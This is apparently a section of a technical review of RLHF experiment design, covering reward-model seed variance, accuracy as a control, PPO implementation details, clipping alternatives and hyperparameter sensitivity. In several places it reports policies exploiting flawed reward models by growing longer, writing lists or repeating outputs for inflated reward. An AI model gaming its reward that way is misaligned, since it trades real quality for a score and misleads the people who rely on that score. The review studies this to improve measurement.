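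On data like their training data, the 25 reward models performed almost equally well. For Reddit summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries, their picks differed more than half the time. Eisenstein and colleagues also ran PPO against one reward model and used pairs of reward models to rank the policy's summaries at intervals. Agreement fell as training went on, and it fell furthest when the KL penalty was weak. Pairs with different pretraining seeds agreed less than pairs that shared one.

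The preference data don't determine how a reward model should score unfamiliar text, so reward models trained with different seeds score it differently. PPO steers the policy towards such text, and the differences carried over to the policies. On a dialogue task, PPO policies trained with three of five reward models came to write about half their answers as lists, although only about 8% of answers in the preference data had that format.

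Published PPO experiments usually repeat the PPO stage over several seeds with a single reward model, which understates how much the whole pipeline varies. Suppose an experimenter trains $m$ reward models and runs PPO $k$ times with each. If reward-model seeds contribute a variance of $\sigma_R^2$ to the final score and PPO seeds contribute $\sigma_P^2$, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{mk}$$

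Suppose the reward model's seed and the PPO seed each add variation with a standard deviation of 2 points (an invented figure). The mean of ten PPO runs with one reward model would appear to have a standard error of 0.6 points, but as an estimate of what the recipe produces, its standard error would be 2.1. Using ten reward models with one PPO run each would reduce that to 0.9. The problem is milder when comparing two optimisers with the same reward model, because anything the reward model's seed adds to both scores cancels. Any part of the seed's effect that differs between the optimisers remains, and more PPO runs with that reward model won't average it out.

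Combining reward models reduces these differences. In best-of-n tests on the summaries, single reward models of the largest size had a mean win rate of 85.3% over the SFT model. Averaging the scores of five models raised this to 87.3% when the models had different fine-tuning seeds and to 90% when they had different pretraining seeds. But averaging can't remove errors that all the models share. With a combined reward, the dialogue policy still wrote lists about half the time, and the summaries doubled in length.

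### Reward-model accuracy as a control

An experimenter might try to hold reward quality fixed by choosing reward models with matching accuracy. This works only if accuracy predicts how good the trained policy will be.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same preference data, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. They then used PPO to train a Llama-3-8B policy on each reward model, without a KL penalty. They treated each reward model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, so the design includes a run that Gao and colleagues did not report, PPO training of a language model directly on the learned gold reward. Wen and colleagues measured each proxy policy's gain in gold score as a share of the gain from that run.

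Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.61 with that share under PPO and 0.75 under best-of-n. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. Accuracy predicted more under PPO when the test pairs set a top-ranked response against a middling one, and more under best-of-n when they set a middling response against a poor one. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to PPO's stronger optimisation, which moves the policy to responses where only distinctions near the top matter.

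In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had nine leading reward models label responses to the same 8,000 prompts, then used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of labels. They rated the resulting models using 12,190 votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models. The original model scored 1178 on the site's rating scale. The nine trained models scored from 1172 to 1216, with four slightly below the original. The lowest-scoring model was trained with the largest reward model, which had 340 billion parameters. A reward model's accuracy on human preference pairs was the best single predictor of these scores, with an overall correlation of 0.77, while RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them. Frick and colleagues caution that the qualities that make a reward model suitable for PPO might be different, because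 PPO carries a greater risk of overoptimisation.

Two later benchmarks support the same caution. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports PPO results for four good reward models built from the same Tulu family as the policy. The reward models scored from 60.0 to 68.7 on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.4. Reward models from other families, or trained on unfamiliar prompts, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-n but lagged in PPO. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, scores on three benchmarks had rank correlations of only 0.03 to 0.37 with results after PPO.

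These correlations vary partly because the studies compared different sets of reward models. Wen and colleagues damaged some of theirs on purpose, and such damage is easy to detect from accuracy. The four reward models in *RewardBench 2* were all good, and the differences in their benchmark scores predicted little about the results of PPO. Frick and colleagues found accuracy more predictive among the leading reward models they compared, but they trained their policies with DPO. A low score is therefore a useful warning, but training with a high-scoring reward model can still produce a poor policy.

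It is less clear whose responses the accuracy test should use. Razin and colleagues found that training worked poorly with reward models that had low accuracy on the policy's own responses, and the *RewardBench 2* results are consistent with this. But when Wen and colleagues built test sets from a single model's responses, using the policy's own responses raised the correlation only slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, and lowered it for best-of-n.

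Some measures may predict policy quality better than plain accuracy does. *R-Align* (2026) studies generative reward models, which write out a rationale before they choose between two responses. The accuracy of these choices predicted the trained policy's quality only weakly, but a score that also required a sound rationale correlated with it at 0.92 to 0.96 on three benchmarks. A reward model that picks the right response for a bad reason will probably fail once the policy writes responses for which that reason leads to the wrong choice.

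Matching reward models on accuracy is a weak control when comparing optimisers. It is safer to use the same reward-model weights in every run and then repeat the comparison with several reward models. Even identical weights are not enough for comparing starting policies, because the same reward model's scores can vary widely across one policy's outputs and only slightly across another's.

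## Holding the reward fixed and changing PPO's implementation

A comparison between versions of PPO doesn't quite hold the reward fixed, even when every run uses the same reward-model weights. PPO implementations usually rescale, clip or penalise the reward model's scores before the policy learns from them, and papers tend to list these steps as implementation details.

### A precedent in robot simulations

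*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed how much such details can matter. It compared PPO with TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization), an older algorithm that directly limits the KL divergence between successive policies. The standard PPO code contained nine additions that the TRPO code lacked, such as a shrinking learning rate and specially scaled initial weights, but researchers had credited PPO's better performance to clipping. Engstrom and colleagues ran both algorithms with and without such additions on three simulated robots, training at least 80 agents for each average below.

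| Average reward | TRPO | TRPO with additions | PPO without additions | PPO with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2791 | 3050 | 2735 | 3292 |
| Hopper | 2043 | 2466 | 2142 | 2513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1030 | 674 | 806 |

The additions raised the reward in all six comparisons, by 132 to 557 points. With the additions in place, PPO beat TRPO by 242 points on Walker2d and 47 on Hopper, but lost by 224 on Humanoid. Clipping was also less important than its reputation suggested. PPO with additions but no clipping beat PPO with clipping but no additions on all three robots, although the researchers had searched for the best set of additions for the version without clipping.

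Two of the nine additions change the reward used in training. One divides it by a running standard deviation, and the other clips it to a fixed range. The effect of the additions is therefore not purely an optimiser effect, even though the robots' tasks stayed the same.

### How ordinary PPO collapsed

Zheng and colleagues studied the same question for RLHF by training a 7-billion-parameter Chinese dialogue model with PPO and a learned reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness. With ordinary PPO, the reward rose and the training losses converged smoothly, but neither people nor GPT-4 found that higher rewards meant better responses. The policy had settled into a few patterns that scored well, which Zheng and colleagues call pattern collapse.

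The problem was visible in three other signals: the KL divergence from the SFT model rose, responses became longer, and perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the generated text is to the policy, so a low value suggests repetitive output. Zheng and colleagues used these signals to judge most of the changes they tried. The table groups those changes by what they alter.

| Change | What it alters | Result |
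|---|---|---|
| Dividing scores by a running standard deviation | Reward | No clear benefit alone |
| Normalising and clipping scores | Reward | Stable for a while |
| KL penalty | Reward | Stable over long runs |
| Bonus for unpredictable text (entropy bonus) | Objective | Stable, but very sensitive to its settings |
| Normalising and clipping advantages | Update | Similar to clipping scores, harder to tune |
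| PPO's clipping range | Update | Little effect |
| Limiting the size of each gradient | Update | No discernible effect |
| Copying the critic from the reward model | Reward signal and update | Similar to starting from the SFT model |

Zheng and colleagues attribute the stability of long runs to constraints on the policy, especially the KL penalty. The entropy bonus could also stabilise training, but training failed when they changed one of the bonus's thresholds by 10%. PPO's clipping range and the gradient limit, the settings that most clearly belong to the optimiser, made little difference.

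However, the choice of signals favours this conclusion. A KL penalty directly lowers the KL divergence, and an entropy bonus directly raises perplexity, so both would appear to stabilise training even if the responses were no better. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they aimed for stability more than final performance.

Their final recipe, PPO-max, normalises and clips the reward scores using their past mean and variance, then subtracts a KL penalty. The critic starts as a copy of the reward model and is trained before PPO begins. The recipe limits gradients, clips the critic's loss, keeps only a small store of past samples and mixes in ordinary language-model training. It ran stably for 10,000 steps. In the English version, people preferred its responses to the SFT model's by 62% to 5% on harmlessness and by 44% to 30% on helpfulness. These votes don't show how much any one change contributed,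 because they compare PPO-max with the SFT model rather than with ordinary PPO.

The parts also interact. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation didn't help alone, but training converged when the team combined it with clipping the critic's loss. Changes to the advantages conflicted with changes to the critic's loss. Testing changes one at a time can therefore produce a ranking that misleads anyone who plans to combine them.

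### What "the reward was fixed" leaves out

One way to classify an implementation change is by whether it changes which policy is best. Reward clipping and the KL penalty do, so they would affect the result even with a perfect optimiser. Limiting gradients or clipping the critic's loss affects only how PPO searches for the best policy.

Zheng and colleagues' reward clipping replaces each score $r$ with

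$$\tilde r = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r-\bar r}{\text{std}(r)},\, -\delta,\, \delta\right)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score. One of the settings they tried was $\delta = 0.3$. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 76% of them lie beyond that limit and become exactly −0.3 or 0.3. The policy then learns little more than whether a response scored above or below average, and an exceptional response earns no more than a fairly good one.

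This also makes any KL penalty stronger relative to the scores. Two clipped scores can differ by at most 0.6, and at a KL coefficient of 0.05, a response whose log ratios add up to 12 incurs a penalty large enough to cancel that difference. Normalising the scores changes the effective KL coefficient even without clipping, as the reward-scale identity shows.

Copying the critic from the reward model is harder to classify. It leaves the best policy unchanged, but the reward model's untrained outputs become the critic's first predictions. For one summary, Huang and colleagues report that a 1-billion-parameter reward model outputs −4.47 after the opening word "Been" and −5.85 after the next word, "with". With a critic copied from this model, the surprise $\delta_t$ for "with" would therefore start at −1.38, before the KL penalty.

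One of Zheng and colleagues' own comparisons has this problem. Their reward model was about as accurate after 200 training steps as after a full pass through the data, but PPO gave unsatisfactory results with the 200-step version. Since they normally copied the critic from the reward model, the poor results could come from worse scores, a worse critic or both.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* concludes from studies like Engstrom and colleagues' that the implementation is part of the algorithm. In RLHF, some implementation details also help define the reward.

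### Small details that change a response's score

Huang and colleagues documented more than 20 implementation details in their reproduction. They used four seeds at each model size and a single learning rate of 3e-6 for the SFT model, the reward model and PPO, whereas the original OpenAI project had searched for a learning rate separately at each stage. A single rate makes the results easier to reproduce, though it may suit some model sizes better than others.

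They also reported their failures, including the two of four runs at 1 billion parameters that overoptimised. Publishing only the best run would have hidden these failures. Four runs are too few to estimate the true failure rate precisely, since the exact 95% interval is 7% to 93%. The seeds applied to all three stages, so the failures can't be attributed to chance in the PPO stage alone.

The program always samples 53 tokens for each summary, then cuts the text at the first end-of-text token. A summary without that token scores −1, whatever the reward model's output. Huang and colleagues warn against the common shortcut of using the same token to end texts and to pad short ones. SFT ignores padding, so the model would never learn to stop, and more of its summaries would score −1. A data-handling choice made before PPO begins can therefore change the rewards that PPO receives.

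The −1 isn't always a penalty, either. One finished summary from an SFT model scored −3.4 with the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. If the summary had lacked an end token, the rule would have raised its score to −1. The trained policies still learned to end their summaries, probably because good summaries score well above −1.

Another detail may explain an odd result. Normalising the rewards in each minibatch made Huang and colleagues' summaries shorter. Their code subtracts the mean $m$ of the token rewards, divides by their standard deviation $s$, then adds the mean back:

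$$R_t' = \frac{R_t - m}{s} + m = \frac{R_t}{s} + m\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

The last term is the same for every token, so its total grows with the length of the summary. Suppose every summary in a minibatch has 30 tokens and a score of 3, and ignore the KL penalty and any padding. Then $m = 0.1$ and $s = 0.54$, so the extra term is −0.086 per token. Ten more tokens would subtract another 0.86, equivalent to losing 0.46 points of the original score.

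This form of normalisation therefore penalises length when the average reward is positive and the standard deviation is below 1, and would reward length if the average were negative. Huang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it depends on how the program treats padding, but the direction matches their result. Reward normalisation also refers to more than one technique. PPO-max rescales the scores before subtracting the KL penalty, whereas this formula rescales whatever is already in the token rewards.

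### The same changes under two kinds of reward

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, made three cumulative changes to PPO. They normalised the advantages, then enlarged the batch, then made the reference model a slowly updated moving average of the policy's weights. The moving reference also changes the reward, because the KL penalty no longer measures distance from the SFT model.

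They tested the changes on dialogue, using a learned reward model, and on two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContest. A program on APPS earned 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise, and CodeContest used a similar reward. The dialogue scores in the table come from a separate reward model. The APPS figures give the share of introductory problems that at least one of five programs solved, and the CodeContest figures give the share of problems that at least one of 1,000 programs solved.

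| | Dialogue | APPS | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| PPO, batch of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| + normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

The three changes together accounted for only about 6% of PPO's gain over the SFT model on dialogue, but on APPS they turned a loss of 20.6 points into a gain of 5.8. Researchers who tested the changes only on dialogue would probably have dismissed them.

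The all-or-nothing reward may be one reason. If 5% of programs pass, a batch of 64 contains about three successes on average, and roughly one batch in 27 contains none. The proportion of successes varies less in larger batches. A learned reward model gives every response a graded score, so a small batch carries more information. But the dialogue model was Llama-2-7B and the programming model was CodeLlama-34B, so the reward isn't the only possible cause.

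PPO's effect seems to depend on the starting model. With the final recipe on the same APPS problems, PPO changed the score by −0.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama model, +2.7 for the 13-billion version and +5.8 for the 34-billion version.

On APPS, the implementation of PPO also determines whether it beats DPO, which is the comparison in the paper's title. Xu and colleagues tested PPO against an iterative form of DPO that labels new samples in each round. With the 34-billion-parameter model, this form of DPO scored 34.2%, well above unimproved PPO and well below the final version of PPO. On dialogue, even unimproved PPO beat DPO, which scored 0.611.

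### Replacing clipping

A change to the clipping rule comes closer to a pure optimiser experiment because it leaves the reward alone. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, replaced PPO's clipped objective with

$$\rho_t \hat A_t - \frac{|\hat A_t|}{2\varepsilon}(\rho_t - 1)^2$$

and called the method CFPO. Take an advantage of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. When a token's probability ratio reaches 1.1, PPO still pushes it up at full strength, while CFPO pushes at half strength. At 1.3, PPO's push is zero, but CFPO pushes the ratio back down. CFPO therefore restrains the policy both inside and outside the clipping range.

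For RLHF, they trained a Llama-3-8B SFT model against a learned reward model. They combined RLOO's advantages with either PPO's clipped objective or CFPO's objective, so neither version had a critic. They ran each version with a KL coefficient of 0.0001 and with no KL penalty. In the table, IFEval tests whether a model obeys precise instructions, and the last column averages six tests of general ability.

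| Training | KL coefficient | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | IFEval | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 5.22 | 3.52 | 59.59 | 60.3 |
| Clipping | 0.0001 | 7.25 | 18.17 | 47.00 | 53.1 |
| Clipping | 0 | 8.15 | 16.39 | 44.12 | 50.5 |
| CFPO | 0.0001 | 11.26 | 17.08 | 55.64 | 57.7 |
| CFPO | 0 | 11.55 | 16.08 | 54.20 | 57.2 |

Raw win rates were similar, but responses grew longer with clipping and stayed about the same length with CFPO. With CFPO, length-controlled scores were 3.4 to 4.0 points higher and the model lost less of its general ability. Under the same reward model, the optimiser therefore affected how much the policy exploited length.

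This could be because CFPO learns more slowly. Çağatan and colleagues kept the default settings of the clipped version. The clipped version's reward rose quickly and then levelled off, while CFPO's rose steadily. An earlier checkpoint from the clipped run might have had the same mix of reward, length and general ability as CFPO. Comparing the two versions at equal reward would help settle this.

The results for the KL coefficient need even more caution. Removing the penalty lowered the clipped model's GSM8K score from 81.3% to 68.3%, but CFPO's only from 79.7% to 78.9%. This difference may reflect an interaction between the penalty and the clipping rule, but ordinary variation between runs is also plausible, because Çağatan and colleagues do not report the spread across seeds. The penalty was also very small. At a coefficient of 0.0001, log ratios that add up to 100 reduce the reward by only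 0.01, and it is hard to see how that could prevent a 13-point drop.

They found a clearer effect when they reused samples. In these experiments, they trained Qwen2.5 models on maths problems with an answer checker and used GRPO as the baseline. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 after training with different numbers of passes over each batch.

| Starting model | Method | 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes | 16 passes |
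|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GRPO | 50.6% | 55.8% | 12.0% | 7.4% |
| 1.5B | CFPO | 51.4% | 57.4% | 53.0% | 38.0% |
| 3B | GRPO | 64.2% | 64.8% | 46.2% | 22.0% |
| 3B | CFPO | 63.4% | 61.6% | 59.4% | 60.4% |
| 7B | GRPO | 73.0% | 72.2% | 71.0% | 0.2% |
| 7B | CFPO | 70.4% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 20.6% |

At two or four passes, neither method was consistently better. With more passes, GRPO collapsed on all three models. The reward and the starting model were the same within each pair, so this is good evidence of an optimiser effect. But the effect appears mainly above the one to four updates per batch that are common in RLHF. CFPO also had failures. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 2.0% on GSM8K after 16 passes, compared with 57.0% after four.

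Whether clipping has any effect can also depend on the training library. Çağatan and colleagues note that, for some recipes, clipping has an effect in verl but not in TRL, both popular libraries, because only verl splits a batch into several successive updates. Two papers can therefore report GRPO with the same clipping range even though clipping had no effect in one of them.

### Why a ranking of changes may not transfer

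With enough seeds, a fixed-reward experiment can show the effect of a change to PPO, but not that PPO caused the original problem. A change may prevent collapse by correcting a fault in the optimiser, or by keeping a sound optimiser away from outputs that the reward model scores wrongly. Zheng and colleagues found that the early trends in length and perplexity were the same under every method they tried, and suggest that the reward model's preferences may be responsible.

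This distinction matters when someone replaces the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curve for PPO gives the gold score as $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose ordinary PPO ends at a KL divergence of 400 and a stabilising change stops it at 55. The first row below reuses the earlier invented example ($\alpha = 0.3$), and the second halves $\beta$, as a larger reward model might.

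| Reward model | Ordinary PPO | With the stabilising change |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to exploit ($\beta = 0.10$) | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Harder to exploit ($\beta = 0.05$) | 3.00 | 1.48 |

The same change prevents training from failing with one reward model and halves the gain with the other. Ranking such changes by final quality would therefore give opposite orders for the two reward models, even though PPO behaves identically in both rows.

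*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a milder version of this pattern. Its developers used a KL penalty, reward shaping and a loss computed over whole responses to stabilise RLHF. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, these changes extended stable training from 350 steps to 950 and improved benchmark scores. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without them, and the results were similar or slightly better. The developers used a different starting model in each case, so the difference may not be due entirely to the size of the reward model.

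## Comparing algorithms under two rewards, and the problem of hyperparameter sensitivity

*Back to Basics*, by Ahmadian and colleagues, is the best-known argument that PPO is poorly suited to RLHF. Schulman and colleagues designed PPO for policies that start random and learn from large, noisy updates, whereas an SFT model already writes sensible text. In a Llama SFT model, Ahmadian and colleagues found that after the first token of a response, the most likely next token had a probability of about 60%, and the top 16 together had more than 90%. They therefore expected gradient noise to be a minor problem, and the bias from a critic to outweigh the benefit of its noise reduction. In their PPO runs, removing clipping did no harm, and the reward rose as they moved $\lambda$ towards 1, which reduces reliance on the critic's predictions.

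REINFORCE with a running-average baseline beat PPO's win rate by 3.1 points on Reddit summaries, 8.7 on dialogue with Pythia and 23.3 on dialogue with Llama. Vanilla policy gradient, which is close to PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and no clipping, beat PPO by 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points in the same three settings. Clipping made little difference, so $\lambda$ may account for much of vanilla policy gradient's lead, and anyone using PPO can set $\lambda$ to 1.

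Ahmadian and colleagues also describe PPO as sensitive to its settings, but they didn't measure that sensitivity. Their robustness tests compare RLOO with RAFT, a method that fine-tunes on the best of several samples. They tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO, and used the lowest, 1e-6, for every algorithm. An even lower rate might have suited PPO better. With Llama, PPO's dialogue responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, so the PPO run may have been poor.

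### Seventeen algorithms and two rewards

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) carried out such a search in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*. The study covers seventeen algorithms and more than 3,500 training runs, all starting from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model already fine-tuned for the task. An earlier version, the workshop paper *Back-to-Basics Revisited*, covered sixteen algorithms.

On Reddit summaries, they trained with either a learned reward model, also with 2 billion parameters, or a fixed rule that combined ROUGE, a measure of overlap with a human-written reference summary, with a length penalty. On a dialogue task about helpfulness and harmlessness, they used only a learned reward model, because overlap with a reference answer makes little sense there. The design is therefore crossed only for summaries, and comparing the rule on summaries with the learned reward on dialogue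 would change the task as well as the reward.

For each algorithm, the search covered three values of each of three settings, which gives 27 combinations. The learning rate was 1e-7, 1e-6 or 1e-5, and the KL coefficient was 0.05, 0.1 or 0.3. The third setting differed between algorithms. For PPO it was the decoding temperature, which controls how often the policy picks unlikely tokens. The search did not cover PPO's clipping range, $\lambda$ or the critic's learning rate, so it provides little evidence about the parts that distinguish PPO from REINFORCE.

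Testing 17 algorithms with 27 hyperparameter combinations each on three task-and-reward pairs would take about 1,400 runs, well under half of the total that Spangher and colleagues report. They report no repeated seeds, so it is unclear what the other runs were.

### PPO's best settings under each reward

| Task and reward | Learning rate | KL coefficient | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, rule | 1e-7 | 0.05 | 2 |
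| Summaries, learned reward | 1e-6 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Dialogue, learned reward | 1e-7 | 0.10 | 1 |

When the reward for summaries changed from the rule to the learned model, PPO's best learning rate rose tenfold and its best KL coefficient doubled. This suggests an interaction between the reward and PPO's settings, but the best settings could easily have differed by chance. If all nine combinations of learning rate and KL coefficient were equally good, and chance determined which scored best under each reward, both settings would differ with probability $\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3}$, or 44%. The nine combinations were probably not equally good, but when several are close, noise can still determine which scores best. For some other algorithms, including IPO and GPO (two relatives of DPO), the best learning rate instead fell, from 5e-7 with the rule to 1e-7 with the learned reward.

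The coarse grid makes this worse. Suppose PPO's true optimum is about 3e-7 under both rewards, halfway between 1e-7 and 1e-6 on a logarithmic scale. The two tested values would then perform about equally, and a tiny difference between runs would look like a tenfold shift in the optimum.

The optimum may also lie outside the grid. With the rule, PPO's best run was in a corner of the grid, at the lowest learning rate, the lowest KL coefficient and the highest temperature. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that a sweep can miss the best performance in this way. The stated grid also doesn't match all the results. The best learning rate for several algorithms was 5e-7, which is not one of the three listed values. PPO's results contain no such value, so some algorithms may have had a finer search than PPO.

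Even if the best KL coefficient really does differ between the two rewards, the difference might not reflect anything about PPO. The reward-scale identity implies that the best coefficient would double if the only difference were that the learned model's scores were twice as spread out as the rule's. The identity doesn't explain the change in learning rate, at least if the code normalises advantages.

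A shift in the optimum also doesn't show how much the wrong settings would lower performance. Measuring that requires the response surface, meaning the average score at every combination of settings, under each reward and over several seeds. A test that needs less compute would run each reward's best settings with the other reward. Suppose the learned reward's best settings gave a 54% win rate with that reward. If the rule's best settings gave 53% with the learned reward, the shift would hardly matter, but if they gave 40%, PPO would need retuning for each reward.

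Both tests need an outcome that means the same thing under both rewards. Spangher and colleagues calculated win rates only for policies trained with learned rewards, so for summaries, their win rates can't show a reward effect or an interaction.

### How much the win rates show

These are the win rates over the SFT model, in per cent, according to two evaluators with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters.

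| Algorithm | Summaries, 2B | Summaries, 7B | Dialogue, 2B | Dialogue, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54 | 58 | 57 | 59 |
| REINFORCE | 60 | 64 | 62 | 67 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 66 | 69 | 64 | 69 |
| GRPO | 65 | 75 | 63 | 68 |

PPO came last of these four in every column, which agrees with Ahmadian and colleagues. But each win rate rests on only 200 prompts. The standard error of a win rate $p$ on $n$ prompts is

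$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} = 0.035$$

or 3.5 points. PPO's 54% on summaries therefore has a 95% interval of about 47% to 61%, so PPO may not have improved on the SFT model at all. The larger evaluator's 58% is 2.3 standard errors above 50%.

A comparison of two algorithms includes the error in both win rates. PPO trailed REINFORCE with baseline by 12 points on summaries with the smaller evaluator. If the two samples are treated as independent, the standard error of that gap is 4.9 points, so the gap is about 2.5 standard errors. On dialogue, the gap is 7 points, or 1.4 standard errors. Spangher and colleagues chose 200 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which holds when the true win rate against the SFT model is about 60%. Two algorithms would have to be about 14 points apart for the same chance.

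The evaluator also makes mistakes. Spangher and colleagues put its accuracy at 70%. If it simply got a random 30% of comparisons wrong, a policy that was truly better on a share $p$ of prompts would have an observed win rate of

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

PPO's 58% would then correspond to a true win rate of 70%, with a standard error of nearly 9 points. But GRPO's 75% would correspond to a true win rate of 112%, which is impossible. The sampled prompts may happen to favour GRPO, or the evaluator may be more accurate when one response is much better. The evaluator may also favour some feature of GRPO's summaries that people care less about. In that case, more prompts would not correct the ranking.

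None of these calculations includes the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one supervised fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and found that the results varied roughly twice as much as the usual evaluation error bar implied. If the same were true of Spangher and colleagues' runs, seeds would add a standard deviation of about 7 points to each win rate. The standard error of the 12-point gap would rise to about 11 points, so a single pair of runs could easily produce a gap that large by chance. Reinforcement learning might vary more or less than supervised training, and repeated runs would be needed to find out.

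### A definition of sensitivity

People often call an algorithm sensitive when changing a setting changes the result a lot. By that standard, almost any algorithm looks sensitive if the sweep includes absurd values. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, instead measure how much an algorithm loses when one setting has to serve for every task. Let $\Gamma(e,h)$ be its score on task $e$ with hyperparameters $h$, averaged over seeds and rescaled so that tasks are comparable. For a set of tasks $\mathcal{E}$, its sensitivity is

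$$\Phi = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \max_h \Gamma(e,h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \Gamma(e,h)$$

The first term is the average score after tuning separately for each task, and the second is the average score of the best single setting. An algorithm can have a narrow optimum and still have a sensitivity of zero if the same setting is best on every task.

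They applied this to PPO on five simulated robot tasks. They tested 625 combinations of the policy's learning rate, the critic's learning rate, $\lambda$ and the entropy bonus, with 200 runs of each combination on each task. Repeating this for several ways of normalising PPO's inputs, advantages and critic targets took more than 4.3 million runs.

All the forms of advantage normalisation tested improved PPO's tuned score but also increased its sensitivity. This can still be worthwhile, because sensitivity is defined as the tuned score minus the score of the best single setting. With the usual normalisation by mean and standard deviation, the tuned score rose by more than the sensitivity, so the best single setting scored higher too, and even someone who never retuned PPO would have gained. With two methods that divide advantages by a range of recent returns, sensitivity rose by more than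 the tuned score, so the best single setting scored lower.

Adkins and colleagues stress that the result depends on the chosen tasks and on how finely the search covers each hyperparameter. For example, including several tasks on which every hyperparameter setting works would make an algorithm look less sensitive.

### Reward scale can look like sensitivity

In RLHF, each pairing of a task with a reward model can take the place of a robot task. The units of the reward then affect the measurement. For example, the earlier reward model B gives scores exactly four times those of A. The table shows invented figures for the rescaled quality of the policy that PPO produces with each reward model.

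| KL coefficient | Reward model A | Reward model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0125 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

Tuning the KL coefficient separately for each reward gives an average of 1.0, and the best single coefficient gives 0.75, so PPO's sensitivity is 0.25. But dividing B's scores by four before training would make the two columns identical. The best coefficient would then be 0.05 for both, and the sensitivity would be zero even though the optimiser hadn't changed. Rescaling the final quality scores, as Adkins and colleagues do, doesn't remove this problem, because the mismatch is between the KL coefficient and the reward used in training.

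GRPO in its basic form would have zero sensitivity in this example because of its built-in normalisation. This is convenient, but a PPO user could apply the same line of arithmetic. A comparison that gives GRPO normalised scores and PPO raw ones tests the normalisation together with the algorithm.

Spangher and colleagues' published results are not enough to calculate $\Phi$ for PPO, because they list only each algorithm's best settings and the definition requires the scores of all settings. Their results suggest that PPO performs worse than several rivals after tuning, but this would not mean that PPO is harder to tune.

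### Tuning budgets and the choice of the best run

A fair comparison needs comparable tuning effort for each algorithm, which can be defined in more than one way. Spangher and colleagues tuned three hyperparameters for every algorithm. Adkins and colleagues count 24 hyperparameters in the original PPO, so tuning three covers a much smaller part of its search space than of REINFORCE's. Giving PPO more runs would explore that space better, but would also hide how much extra tuning PPO needs. One solution is to report each algorithm's best result after 5, 10 and 27 attempts. An algorithm that starts behind and catches up needs more tuning, whereas one that stays behind is more likely to be worse.

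The best score from many runs is also partly due to luck. If 27 settings are equally good and their measured scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest will be about 6 points above the average. If another algorithm has the same average but a standard deviation of 6 points, its best run will be about 12 points above. Comparing algorithms by their best runs therefore favours the less stable one. Experimenters can correct for this by rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds and reporting the average of the new runs.

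Choosing by the reward used in training creates a different problem. Suppose PPO and a slower algorithm give these results with a learned reward model.

| KL coefficient (invented example) | PPO reward | PPO win rate | Slower algorithm's reward | Slower algorithm's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 58% | 0.8 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 66% | 1.2 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 3.0 | 41% | 1.5 | 63% |

Choosing each algorithm's highest-reward run gives PPO a win rate of 41% and the slower algorithm 63%. Choosing runs by win rate on a separate set of prompts reverses the ranking, with PPO at 66% and the slower algorithm at 63%. PPO appears worse under the first rule because it optimised a flawed reward more thoroughly.

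Both main studies are open to this problem. Ahmadian and colleagues reported results for the checkpoint that the training reward model scored highest on test prompts. Spangher and colleagues filtered runs by a combination of reward and ROUGE, and acknowledged that some policies earned artificially high rewards by repeating the same output. ROUGE gives some protection against this when the learned model supplies the reward, but much less when the rule does, because ROUGE is then part of the reward.

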